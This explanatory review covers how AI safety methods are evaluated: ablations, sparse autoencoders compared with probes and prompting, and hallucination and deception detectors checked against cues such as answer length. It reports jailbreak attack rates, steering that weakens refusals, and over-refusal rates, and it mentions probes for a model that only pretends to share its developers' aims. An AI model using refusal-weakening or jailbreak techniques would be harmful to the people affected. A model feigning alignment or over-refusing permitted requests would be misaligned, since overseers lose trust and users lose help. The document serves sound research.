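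ASCL also includes a new reinforcement learning algorithm. The model can look up the rules or answer directly, and the algorithm gives extra weight to whichever it does less often. The researchers compared this algorithm with GRPO, a standard one, on the smallest of their three models. The overall score, which combines safety, willingness to answer harmless requests, and reasoning, was 85.5 after the first training stage, 89.2 after GRPO and 89.8 after the new algorithm. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore produced 3.7 points of the 4.3-point gain, and switching to the new algorithm added 0.6. The new algorithm did better on reasoning (79.1 against 76.5) but slightly worse on safety (98.9 against 99.1) and over-refusal (6.0% against 4.4%). The researchers ran each safety test only once, so differences this small on safety could be noise.

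*AUDITPLAN* (Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal, 2026) compares its method with several alternatives to narrow down the source of its gain. The model writes a short structured plan before it answers, naming the type of threat and the intended action. During reinforcement learning, a "gated" reward gives a safe answer full credit only if the plan is also correct. The alternatives used the same 3-billion-parameter model and reinforcement learning data.

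| Version | Attack success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated model | 63.0% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuned on plans, no reinforcement learning | 26.7% | 10.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, answer only | 20.5% | 15.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, free-form explanation before the answer | 18.9% | 9.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, structured plan with ordinary reward | 24.0% | 11.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, structured plan with gated reward | 11.6% | 2.0% |

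The version with a free-form explanation fell well short of the full method, so reasoning of any kind before the answer isn't enough. The plan by itself wasn't enough either. With an ordinary reward, the version with a plan resisted attacks less well than the version that only answered, though it refused fewer harmless requests. Changing only the reward rule cut attack success from 24.0% to 11.6%, so most of the gain in this experiment depends on the gate.

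The gate needs something to check, so the plan and gate can't be tested in all four combinations. A gate could in principle check a free-form explanation instead of a structured plan, but no version in the table does that, so the results don't show that the plan has to be structured.

Jampani and colleagues trained the full method with three random seeds and each alternative with one. Attack success across the three runs had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, which is small compared with the 12-point gap. But in their significance test, they treated the result of the single run with the ordinary reward as exact, although another seed might have given a different result.

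### Random substitutes

When a method is supposed to work by finding the right thing to change, researchers can test this by changing something at random instead. *SafeEvo* includes a control that updates randomly chosen parameters. Averaged over four seeds, these random updates produced between 62% and 79% of the method's reduction in attack success on HarmBench, relative to the untreated models. Choosing the right parameters accounts for the remaining 21% to 38%, a real contribution but smaller than comparing the method only with the untreated models would suggest.

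For over-refusal, the choice of parameters mattered even less. On the Llama model, unrestricted fine-tuning raised refusals of safe prompts from 0.8% to 18.8%. The rate was 2.8% when only random parameters were updated and 1.6% when only the parameters chosen by the method were. On the other two models, updating random parameters led to slightly fewer refusals of safe prompts than the method did. Most of the advantage over unrestricted fine-tuning therefore came from updating few parameters rather than from selecting particular ones.

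The control also tied with the method in one case. When the researchers trained the Qwen model on pairs of better and worse answers, both versions reduced attack success on HarmBench to zero. The score couldn't go any lower, so the benchmark couldn't show whether the choice of parameters still mattered.

Random controls are just as useful for testing interpretability tools. For example, researchers can compare sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal signals into simpler features, with partly randomized versions of them.

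### When adding a part makes things worse

An ablation can also show that a part does harm. For example, *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models to solve math problems with a deliberately simple form of reinforcement learning that had a single stage and fixed settings. One of its models averaged 54.9% on nine benchmarks, while a competing method with nine training stages averaged 53.1% and used about twice as much computation.

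The researchers then added two common tricks to the plain recipe, which had scored 55% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult math competition. Adding a penalty for overlong answers lowered the score to 50%, and also adding a more forgiving answer checker lowered it to 45%. According to He and colleagues, the penalty made the model settle too early on a narrow range of answers. The penalty had worked in an earlier system, so whether it helps evidently depends on the rest of the recipe.

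The experiment never tested the answer checker without the penalty, so the second drop of 5 points could come from the checker itself or from its interaction with the penalty. Only testing that combination would show which. The scores separated only after about 2,000 training steps, so a shorter ablation would probably have found no difference.

The study tested only two tricks on one small model, so it can't show that complicated training methods are generally worse, as the researchers acknowledge. They also can't tell which feature of their recipe makes it work. The result is still a good reason to test a standard trick before adding it to a safety method, even if the trick helped elsewhere.

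### What an ablation cannot settle

A method's settings usually suit the full method. Removing a part may change the best learning rate or training length, so if researchers keep the old settings, poor tuning can make the missing part look more important than it is. Poor tuning can also make an added part look worse than it is. *JustRL* added tricks to a recipe whose settings already worked without them, and retuning might have recovered some of the lost performance. In a fair ablation, as in a fair baseline comparison, researchers run the same modest search over settings for every version.

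An ablation with only one run per version, like the one by Chen and colleagues, is weak evidence. In *SafeEvo*, the attack success rate of the random control had a standard deviation of 3.4 to 7.0 points across four seeds, depending on the model. With that much variation, a single run can't establish the 1-point credit of a redundant part. Interactions are even harder to measure because they combine four scores, each with its own error. Ablations therefore need confidence intervals and as many seeds as the main result, but researchers often do fewer runs for them.

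Even a flawless ablation can't rule out that a simpler method of another kind would work as well, so Ellington and colleagues treat ablations and simple baselines as separate requirements. Wang and colleagues ran both for ASCL. On their smallest model, a short safety instruction raised the average safety score from 65.7% to 77.9% but also raised over-refusal from 6.0% to 12.5%. The full method raised the safety score to 98.9% and left over-refusal at 6.0%. This comparison shows that the short instruction could not replace the full method, which an ablation that rewrote the training data could not have shown.

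## Do sparse autoencoders beat prompts and linear probes?

Interpretability researchers have put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders. In early 2025, several groups compared them with prompts and simple classifiers, and the simple methods usually performed better. Defenders of sparse autoencoders have since answered part of the criticism.

### Activations, probes and steering vectors

A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers, called its activations, which every layer of the network updates. The list has 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in the space of possible activations. For example, when a text is about baseball, its activations tend to lie further along one direction.

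A linear probe uses such a direction to detect a concept. Researchers collect texts with and without the concept, record the activations x for each text, and fit a set of weights w, usually by logistic regression:

probe score = w · x + b

The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The constant b shifts the score, and a higher score means the concept is more likely to be present.

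A difference-in-means vector is simpler still, because it needs only two averages:

v = (average x with the concept) − (average x without it)

With just two activations per token, the averages might be (4, 1) with the concept and (1, 2) without it. Then v = (3, −1), so a high first number and a low second number are both evidence of the concept. The detection score for a new text is v · x.

Steering uses a direction to change what the model writes. While the model generates text, researchers add a multiple of the vector to its activations:

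x′ = x + αv

The strength α is hard to set because the text doesn't change if α is too low and becomes incoherent if it is too high. Researchers call these probes and vectors "dense" because they use all the activations at once. They all require someone to name a concept in advance and supply labelled examples.

### What sparse autoencoders add

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few items in a very long list. It works in two steps:

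z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns the activations x into z, a much longer list of feature values. The function σ sets low values to zero, so only a few features are active at a time. Each feature has a fixed direction in the decoder, which multiplies that direction by the feature's value and adds up the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. Training minimizes

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

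The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Some versions penalize the sum of the feature values or fix the number of active features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 features for the 2,304 activations of Gemma-2-2B and aimed for 80 to 320 active features per token.

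The list is so long because networks appear to store more concepts than they have activations, by letting the concepts' directions overlap. A single neuron therefore often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers hoped each feature would respond to only one. Training the autoencoder needs no labelled data. Afterwards, a language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description of it, such as "mentions of living rooms".

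To steer with feature f, researchers replace its value z_f with a chosen value α, run the decoder, and add back whatever part of x the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. The other terms cancel, which leaves

x′ = x + (α − z_f) d_f

where d_f is the feature's direction in the decoder. This is almost the same operation as dense steering, since both add a multiple of one vector. The main difference is where the vector comes from, so comparing the two tests whether training without labels finds better directions than averaging labelled examples.

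Safety researchers hoped sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would provide much more than a new source of steering vectors. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, published in March 2025 by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes the hope that SAE features would be the true concepts inside the model. With a list of those concepts, researchers might learn whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims, or trace the cause of a strange failure. They might also notice things nobody had thought to look for, a task less suited to a probe trained on labelled examples.

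Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check a sparse autoencoder's features against. For years, researchers mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations. Smith and colleagues argued that a tool good enough for the field's ambitious aims should already beat a well-built baseline on some measurable task.

### Steering a model towards a concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison for steering. It tested two sizes of Gemma-2 on 500 concepts, each with a short description and examples of text with and without the concept. The descriptions came from the labels of an autoencoder's features, which should have given autoencoders an advantage if the labels were accurate.

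The steered model receives an ordinary instruction that has nothing to do with the concept. An LLM judge then rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used the same scoring. In one example, a model steered towards "China" was asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and recommended sights in Beijing. The answer got 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for following the instruction, so it scored 0 overall, although the ordinary average would be 1. In another, a model steered towards "alcohol" correctly translated "good evening" into French, then added a warning about excessive drinking. Its ratings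 of 2, 2 and 1 gave a score of 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5.

Prompting, which meant telling the model to include the concept, scored 0.894 on average. Difference-in-means vectors scored 0.239 and sparse autoencoders 0.165. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, scored much higher than the autoencoders but lower than prompting.

Difference-in-means vectors also scored poorly, but steering with a single vector can work much better. *AxBench* introduced ReFT-r1, which adds one vector per concept, as the other two methods do, but trains that vector on labelled examples. It averaged about 0.54, more than twice the difference-in-means score and not far below LoRA. Steering performance therefore depends heavily on how the vector is obtained, and autoencoder vectors performed worst of the three kinds.

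Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting can seem an unfair baseline because developers had trained these models to follow instructions. That training helps explain the size of the gap, but a developer who wants a model to mention a concept should still write an instruction. The objection doesn't explain why autoencoders did worse than difference-in-means vectors.

Their main reply is that *AxBench* used badly chosen features. They replaced labels written by a language model with the tags, such as "baseball", that users give their questions on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They looked for features that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive in others, filtered out features with little direct effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. In several forums, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*.

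A control experiment supports this explanation. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 randomly chosen features and their existing labels, the scores were about as low as those in *AxBench*, so the higher scores don't simply reflect a more generous test. The features their procedure selected also steered better than random ones when both kept their original labels. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found a similar effect with another selection method, which raised the average steering score from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B and from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B.

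The comparison with LoRA is still weaker than it looks. The LoRA score comes from *AxBench*'s 500 concepts, while the autoencoder scores come from the tags that best matched a feature. Prompting also scored higher on these tags than on *AxBench*'s concepts, perhaps because the tags are simpler, and LoRA might have too if it had been trained on them. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, and their method failed on Llama-3.1-8B. The sparse autoencoders didn't outperform prompting, although the paper's subtitle says that they "can" outperform simple baselines.

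On the concept rating alone, the autoencoders mostly matched prompting. They lagged mainly in fluency and following instructions, which fits the researchers' description of feature steering as controlled damage to the model.

Scores from different versions of this test are not comparable. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), LoRA scored 0.914 on the same 500 concepts, higher than prompting scored in *AxBench*. But that study used shorter answers and different instructions, so it doesn't show that LoRA beats prompting. Comparisons within one study are safer. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steered text towards six levels of an educational scale that runs from remembering facts to creating something new. Its sparse method beat dense steering at five levels, sometimes narrowly (1.399 against 1.389 at one level).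 Sparse features can therefore match or slightly beat dense vectors when researchers choose and optimize them carefully.

### Detecting a concept

*AxBench* also tested whether each method could tell texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. Autoencoders had an AUROC of 0.695 when the researchers chose features by their existing automatic labels, and 0.917 when they used labelled examples to pick the best feature for each concept. The autoencoders evidently contained features that tracked most of the concepts, but the automatic labels often pointed to the wrong ones. Choosing features with labelled examples gives up the autoencoder's main advantage, because anyone with such examples can train a linear probe on them.

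A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the word counts of a text and not the model's activations, scored 0.914. The best features scored 0.917 and guessing scores 0.5, so word counts achieved about 99% of the features' advantage over guessing (0.414 out of 0.417). A language model had written the test texts, and those about a given concept tended to share telltale words. A high score on this test therefore doesn't show that a detector has found how the model represents the concept.

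Smith and colleagues set a harder task: detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma-2-9B, even when a jailbreak disguised it. Their 4,046 training examples included harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless instructions from another dataset, with four jailbreaks added. They also included requests that only look harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous question contains. The 3,850 final test examples used other datasets, two new jailbreaks and new kinds of requests that only look harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

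Dense probes, which use every activation, did better on the unfamiliar data than probes that used a few autoencoder features. The team had expected the reverse, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. The dense probe's AUROC was 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the final test. Probes that used a single feature couldn't fit the training data, and probes with about 20 features did well on familiar data but clearly worse on the final test. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

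The autoencoders also seem to have discarded useful information. Training a dense probe on the reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activations x lowered its AUROC by only 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on the final test.

The dense probe scored 0.999, so an autoencoder had almost no room to beat it on this test. The autoencoder could still have tied, so its loss is informative, but the result can't show how autoencoders would do on tasks that are difficult for linear probes.

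In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where sparse autoencoder features could help a probe. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They made the task harder in four ways: very few training examples, very unequal numbers of yes and no answers, wrong labels in the training data, and test texts that differed from the training texts. In each case, features that matched real concepts should have helped a probe ignore irrelevant detail.

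Their main comparison imitates a researcher choosing from a set of tools. For each dataset, the researcher trains five ordinary kinds of classifier, picks the one that does best on validation data, and records its score on separate test data. The researcher then repeats this with autoencoder probes added to the set. If those probes are useful, the average test score should rise. Under normal conditions, an autoencoder probe did best on validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding the probes also did not meaningfully improve the score when data were scarce or unbalanced. Wrong labels and unfamiliar test texts make validation data misleading, so for those conditions the team compared an autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, and logistic regression did better on average.

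A feature labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the test sentences into French. The score fell because the feature responded to the English phrase but not to the French one, so the label described a broader concept than the feature detected.

An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues investigated why. When the autoencoder and baseline probes both used only the last token of a text, the autoencoder probes won on 2.2% of datasets. The Anthropic study had instead used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. Doing the same on 60 datasets raised the autoencoder probes' win rate to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token. When the team compared them with a dense probe that learns which tokens to focus on,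 the win rate fell to 8.7%, which shows that most of the apparent advantage had come from using the whole text.

These results don't rule out better autoencoder probes. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning might help and that probing is only an indirect measure of an autoencoder's usefulness. Even a perfect list of the model's concepts might improve probes only slightly.

Smith and colleagues didn't think their own experiment was enough reason to change direction. But after also considering *AxBench*, the work of Kantamneni and colleagues and a negative result on unlearning, they gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They kept using sparse autoencoders for specific purposes and suggested that the field had over-invested in them. They also concluded that linear probes could already monitor for unsafe behavior with little compute, although probes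 for deception have their own difficulties.

### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues questioned the standard evidence that autoencoders find real concepts. They first tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some used much more often than others. Four autoencoder designs each captured about 71% of the variation in these activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the fourth recovered 43%. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

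The true directions are unknown in real models, so the researchers compared fully trained autoencoders with three partly random versions. The first fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained everything else. The second did the same with the encoder's weights, which determine when each feature is active. The third, called "soft-frozen", let each decoder direction move only a limited distance from its random starting point. If the usual measures detect real concepts, fully trained autoencoders should easily beat all three versions.

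| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| How well a written label predicts when a feature is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of a probe that uses one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a subject without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The small gaps slightly overstate how well the random versions did, because no single version achieved all three scores. The autoencoder with fixed random directions reached 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on editing facts, while the soft-frozen one reached 0.66 on probing and 0.73 on editing. Across two language models and several designs, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Training helps, but less than one would expect if training alone made the features meaningful.

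The soft-frozen directions are also less random than their name suggests. Each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point (1 means an identical direction). Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction of length 1 can still have a component of up to 0.6 that is learned from data. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces the maximum learned component to about 0.31. Under that limit, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained version, so most of the result survives.

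An autoencoder with tens of thousands of features will contain some that match a concept by chance, and single-feature probing selects the best match. Selecting chance matches may also have inflated *AxBench*'s figure of 0.917 for features chosen with labelled data. At a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, editing scores ranged only from 0.49 to 0.51 whether or not parts of the autoencoder were random, so the test could hardly distinguish a good autoencoder from a bad one at that layer. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of the evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

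Other work also casts doubt on the idea of a single true list of concepts. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes earlier findings that autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds learn substantially different features. As a set, though, the features from each run cover similar parts of the activation space. The autoencoders may therefore capture something stable about the model even if the individual features are partly arbitrary.

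### Steering refusals at equal strength

Supporters of sparse autoencoders also argue that changing a few selected features should alter a behavior while disturbing the rest of the model less. Luo, Liang and Xuan tested this claim on refusals in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (July 2026). They weakened a model's tendency to refuse, either by switching off features or by dense steering, and compared the effects when both methods changed the activations by the same total amount.

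On Gemma-2-9B, switching off autoencoder features at first looked more efficient than dense steering, largely because of where the researchers applied each method. They switched off features at one layer but spread dense steering across every layer, so each layer received only a small part of the dense change. When they restricted dense steering to the same layer, it had a larger effect than the autoencoder at all three strengths they compared. A second judge confirmed the reversal.

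Autoencoders also had a large advantage on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B, but Luo and colleagues ran only the all-layer comparison on those models. The same mismatch could explain some or all of that advantage.

Strengthening refusals is closer to what a developer would want. Before steering, Gemma-2-9B complied with about 91% of the harmful requests in this test and solved 70% of a set of school math problems. The table shows the results when both methods changed the activations by the same amount.

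| Method | Harmful compliance rate | Math problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Dense steering | 29.1% | 67.5% |
| Autoencoder features | 11.7% | 39.8% |

The autoencoder scored best on safety but seriously damaged the model's reasoning. To compare the methods at equal safety, the researchers estimated how much each would lower the model's score on the math problems if it brought harmful compliance down to 30%. The estimated drop was about 3 percentage points for dense steering and about 19 for the autoencoder. These figures come from one model and three splits of the test prompts.

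Steering can also mislead an LLM judge. When Luo and colleagues switched off a large set of features in Gemma-2-2B, one judge classed 47.7% of the answers as unsafe, even after an automatic filter had removed incoherent text. A judge that checked whether the answers did what the harmful request asked for put the figure at 0.8%. Relying on the first judge would have greatly overstated the autoencoder's control over the model.

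### Debugging and discovery

In all of these tests, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are poorly suited to such tasks and should be used to find concepts that nobody specified. A probe can't do this because it is trained to detect a concept chosen in advance. An auditor might use an autoencoder to find an unexpected factor that biases a model's answers, or a medical researcher might use one to find an unknown predictor of disease.

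An early version of the DeepMind project's dataset contained questions only among the harmless requests, so a probe could have learned to look for question marks instead of harmful intent. The team noticed because one of the autoencoder features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. They corrected the data before the final comparison, which probably improved the linear probe's score. The comparison therefore didn't measure the autoencoder's contribution to fixing the dataset.

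Simple baselines can also reproduce some findings made with sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that responded to ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known dataset had labelled as grammatical. They later found that logistic regression flagged such sentences too. In another dataset, they used a feature to discover that AI-written texts ended in a period more often than human ones did, but checking which words most strongly activated a linear probe could have shown the same thing. On the sentences that the grammar dataset had mislabelled, however, the single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. An autoencoder can also separate several patterns that a probe would combine into one score.

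The evidence shows that current sparse autoencoders don't generally detect or steer known concepts better than simple methods do, and that accurate reconstruction and plausible labels don't prove that the features are the model's own concepts. Autoencoders may still be useful for discovery, and Jørgensen and Hansen's results show that well-chosen features steer much better than *AxBench* suggested. But most of the evidence for discovery consists of individual examples, and few studies have tested whether researchers with an autoencoder find more hidden problems than equally skilled researchers who use only probes and a careful reading of the data.

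## Do hallucination and deception detectors beat surface cues such as length?

On AxBench, a classifier that only counted words detected concepts almost as well as the best sparse autoencoder features. Detectors for deception and for hallucinations (false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact) can also score well by relying on surface cues. A surface cue is a feature of the text, such as the length of an answer or an opening "No", that tends to accompany the label but isn't what the detector is meant to find. A detector that relies on such a cue may fail when that pattern changes.

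A detector can achieve a high AUROC using only the length of an answer. Suppose a test contains 100 essays, 90 of them with a hallucination, and 100 one-line answers, 30 of them with a hallucination. Within each group, length is unrelated to accuracy. Essays make up 75% of the 120 hallucinated answers, and one-liners make up 87.5% of the 80 sound ones. If we draw one answer at random from each set, the hallucinated one is an essay and the sound one a one-liner 0.75 × 0.875 = 66% of the time. Another 31% of the time, both are of the same kind, and length picks out the hallucinated one in half of those cases. The AUROC is therefore about 0.66 + 0.31/2 = 0.81, although the detector can only tell essays from one-liners.

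Researchers can check for this with a cue-only baseline, a trivial detector that uses only the cue and is scored on the same data. If length alone scores 0.81 and a new detector scores 0.83, there is not yet evidence that the new detector does much more than measure length.

### When the scoring rule penalizes long answers

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-examined six hallucination detectors on about 11,600 factual questions from the NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD datasets. Two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answered the questions. Perplexity, the simplest detector, measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. Length-normalized entropy averages a similar measure of uncertainty over several sampled answers. Semantic entropy samples ten answers, groups them by meaning and measures how much the meanings vary. Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet measure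 how spread out the model's internal activations are.

To test a detector, researchers first need to know which answers are wrong. Many papers had decided this with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer:

ROUGE-L = 2 × shared words / (words in answer + words in reference)

"Shared words" means the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. An answer scoring below 0.3 counts as a hallucination. One question asks when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference is "1813". Mistral replied with a correct 12-word sentence ending in 1813, which scores 2 × 1 / (12 + 1) = 0.15, so it counts as a hallucination. When the reference is a single word, no answer of six or more words can pass, because 2 × 1 / (6 + 1) is 0.29. The wrong answer "23 episodes" passes with a score of 0.5 when the right answer is "24 episodes".

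The word-overlap rule marked 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers as correct, while an LLM judge marked 39.0% as correct. Any detector that rates long answers as more likely to be wrong will agree with the word-overlap rule, whether or not it has detected an error. The table shows average AUROC over the three datasets under both labelling methods.

| Detector | Llama, word overlap | Llama, LLM judge | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, LLM judge |
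|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |
| Length of one answer | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
| Average length of ten answers | 0.780 | 0.680 | 0.864 | 0.645 |

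Under word-overlap scoring, the length of a single answer beat all six detectors on both models. With the LLM judge, every detector did worse on Mistral. Perplexity on NQ-Open fell the most, from 0.852 to 0.584, losing about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but it divides by the lower score. Dividing by the original score gives 31%. The changes were smaller on Llama, where three of the six detectors scored slightly higher with the judge.

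Length also became a much weaker detector under the judge, but average length still beat three of the six detectors on Llama and four on Mistral. Semantic entropy stayed ahead on both models. With five example answers in the prompt, its lead over the best length measure shrank to about 0.02 on each model (0.773 against 0.751, and 0.732 against 0.713). Picking the best of three length measures after the fact slightly favors length, so the claim that length rivals complex detectors holds for the weaker ones but not quite for semantic entropy. Eigenscore seems the closest to simply measuring length, with a correlation to answer length of 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral.

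These results depend on the judge being accurate. Three annotators labelled 200 of Mistral's answers, and the judge matched their labels far better than word overlap did (agreement of 0.72 against 0.14). The researchers chose answers on which the judge and word overlap disagreed, so these figures don't describe typical answers.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out when a faulty scoring rule distorts the ranking of detectors. If the rule's errors are unrelated to the detector's scores, they pull every AUROC towards 0.5 but favor no detector. If the same factor influences both, the ranking is wrong. They compared eight detection methods across four models, four datasets and seven scoring rules. Length baselines were competitive under rules based on word overlap or text similarity but came last under LLM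 judges, a worse result than in *The Illusion of Progress*. Santilli and colleagues warn, however, that using one language model as both the judge and part of the detector could create a new shared bias, and such a bias would be harder to notice than a length bias.

### When longer answers really are worse

Length can also legitimately predict hallucinations, because longer answers tend to make more statements that could be wrong. If each statement independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, an answer with ten statements has a 65% chance of containing at least one error.

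In *HalluCXR*, Wang and Li (2026) found that answer length was a strong predictor of hallucination in a medical task. They asked six models three kinds of question about 856 chest X-rays and checked the 15,408 answers against findings from the radiologists' reports. Answers with a hallucination averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for those without one. A logistic regression that used only length reached an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's stated confidence, the type of question and the number of abnormalities in the image raised it to 0.858.

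The difference is small, so those three extra features add little to length. The larger model didn't include a purpose-built hallucination detector, so the result doesn't show that length beats one. The 0.843 is higher than the 0.782 that Wang and Li report for raw length over all the answers. A regression on length alone ranks answers in the same order as length itself, so the two figures probably come from different subsets of the data.

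Much of the pooled score also reflects the type of question, as in the invented test. Requests for a differential diagnosis drew long answers that nearly always contained a hallucination, while yes/no questions drew short answers that did so much less often. Within each type, length was a weaker guide:

| Type of question | AUROC of length |
|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 0.789 |
| Open-ended report | 0.645 |
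| Yes/no question about one finding | 0.449 |

For yes/no questions, length did slightly worse than guessing. A hospital could still use a character count to choose which long reports a radiologist should check first, since it is free and needs no access to the model. But a character count can't identify which sentence is false, and it would be useless for a service that only asks yes/no questions.

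### Comparing detectors at equal length

The direct way to rule out length is to compare answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) did this for AI agents that send commands to other software. Suppose a user says only "I want to fly to Sydney" and the agent books a flight for a date it made up. The researchers count this as a hallucination even if the date is plausible, because the user never gave one.

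Their detector, the Latent Critic, is a small set of added weights that processes the agent's internal activations while the agent writes a command. It then names any detail that the user didn't supply. The researchers compared it mainly with an external judge, a language model of about the same size that sees only the text. They trained both on the same 16,000 examples with the same settings and output format, so the comparison nearly isolates the value of access to the agent's activations.

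With Qwen3-4B as the agent, the critic had an AUROC of 0.966 and the judge 0.915. A linear probe on the unmodified activations scored 0.782. Semantic entropy, the strongest detector in *The Illusion of Progress*, scored only 0.639, because an agent that makes up a date is often completely confident in it.

The researchers then sorted the commands by length into four equal groups and also looked at the longest tenth separately.

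| Length in characters | Latent Critic | External judge |
|---|---|---|
| 51–89 | 0.966 | 0.894 |
| 90–127 | 0.965 | 0.926 |
| 128–173 | 0.980 | 0.968 |
| 174–853 | 0.955 | 0.903 |
| Longest tenth (292 or more) | 0.865 | 0.803 |

A detector that relied on length would fall towards 0.5 within a narrow length band, because the commands there hardly differ in length. The critic stayed above 0.95 in all four groups, which is good evidence that it responds to something other than length. Its lead over the judge is less certain. The critic was ahead in every group, but in the third the gap is within the margin of error. The longest tenth contains only 31 commands and the other groups about 75 each, too few to settle the matter one group at a time.

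Length bands control only for length, so Vijayvargiya and Lokesh checked another obvious cue, whether the value in the command appears word for word in the conversation. 73.2% of the values that users had supplied appeared there, but so did 51.1% of the made-up ones, since an agent may copy a number that the user gave for another purpose. A detector based on this cue alone reached 0.670, far below the critic.

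Neither control guarantees that the critic's lead will carry over to other models. On unfamiliar tasks, the critic still led with Qwen3-4B (0.925 against 0.884), but with a Llama-based agent the scores were 0.649 and 0.630. A detector that passes a control for surface cues can still fail on new data for other reasons.

### Finding beliefs without labels

Detectors of lies have an additional problem, because researchers need to know what the model believes. Contrast-consistent search was an influential early attempt to find this out without any labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They recorded the activations for both texts and subtracted the average of each group, so that a probe couldn't simply detect the word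 "Yes". They then trained a linear probe to assign each text a probability of being true by minimizing

loss = (p_yes + p_no − 1)² + min(p_yes, p_no)²

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is true. The second stops the probe from assigning 50% to both. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

This formula has no term for truth, so any feature that reliably differs between the two texts can make the loss small. The method also doesn't identify which of its two groups of answers is the true one, so someone has to decide that afterwards. If researchers label the groups in whichever way gives the higher accuracy, even a useless probe will average somewhat more than 50%.

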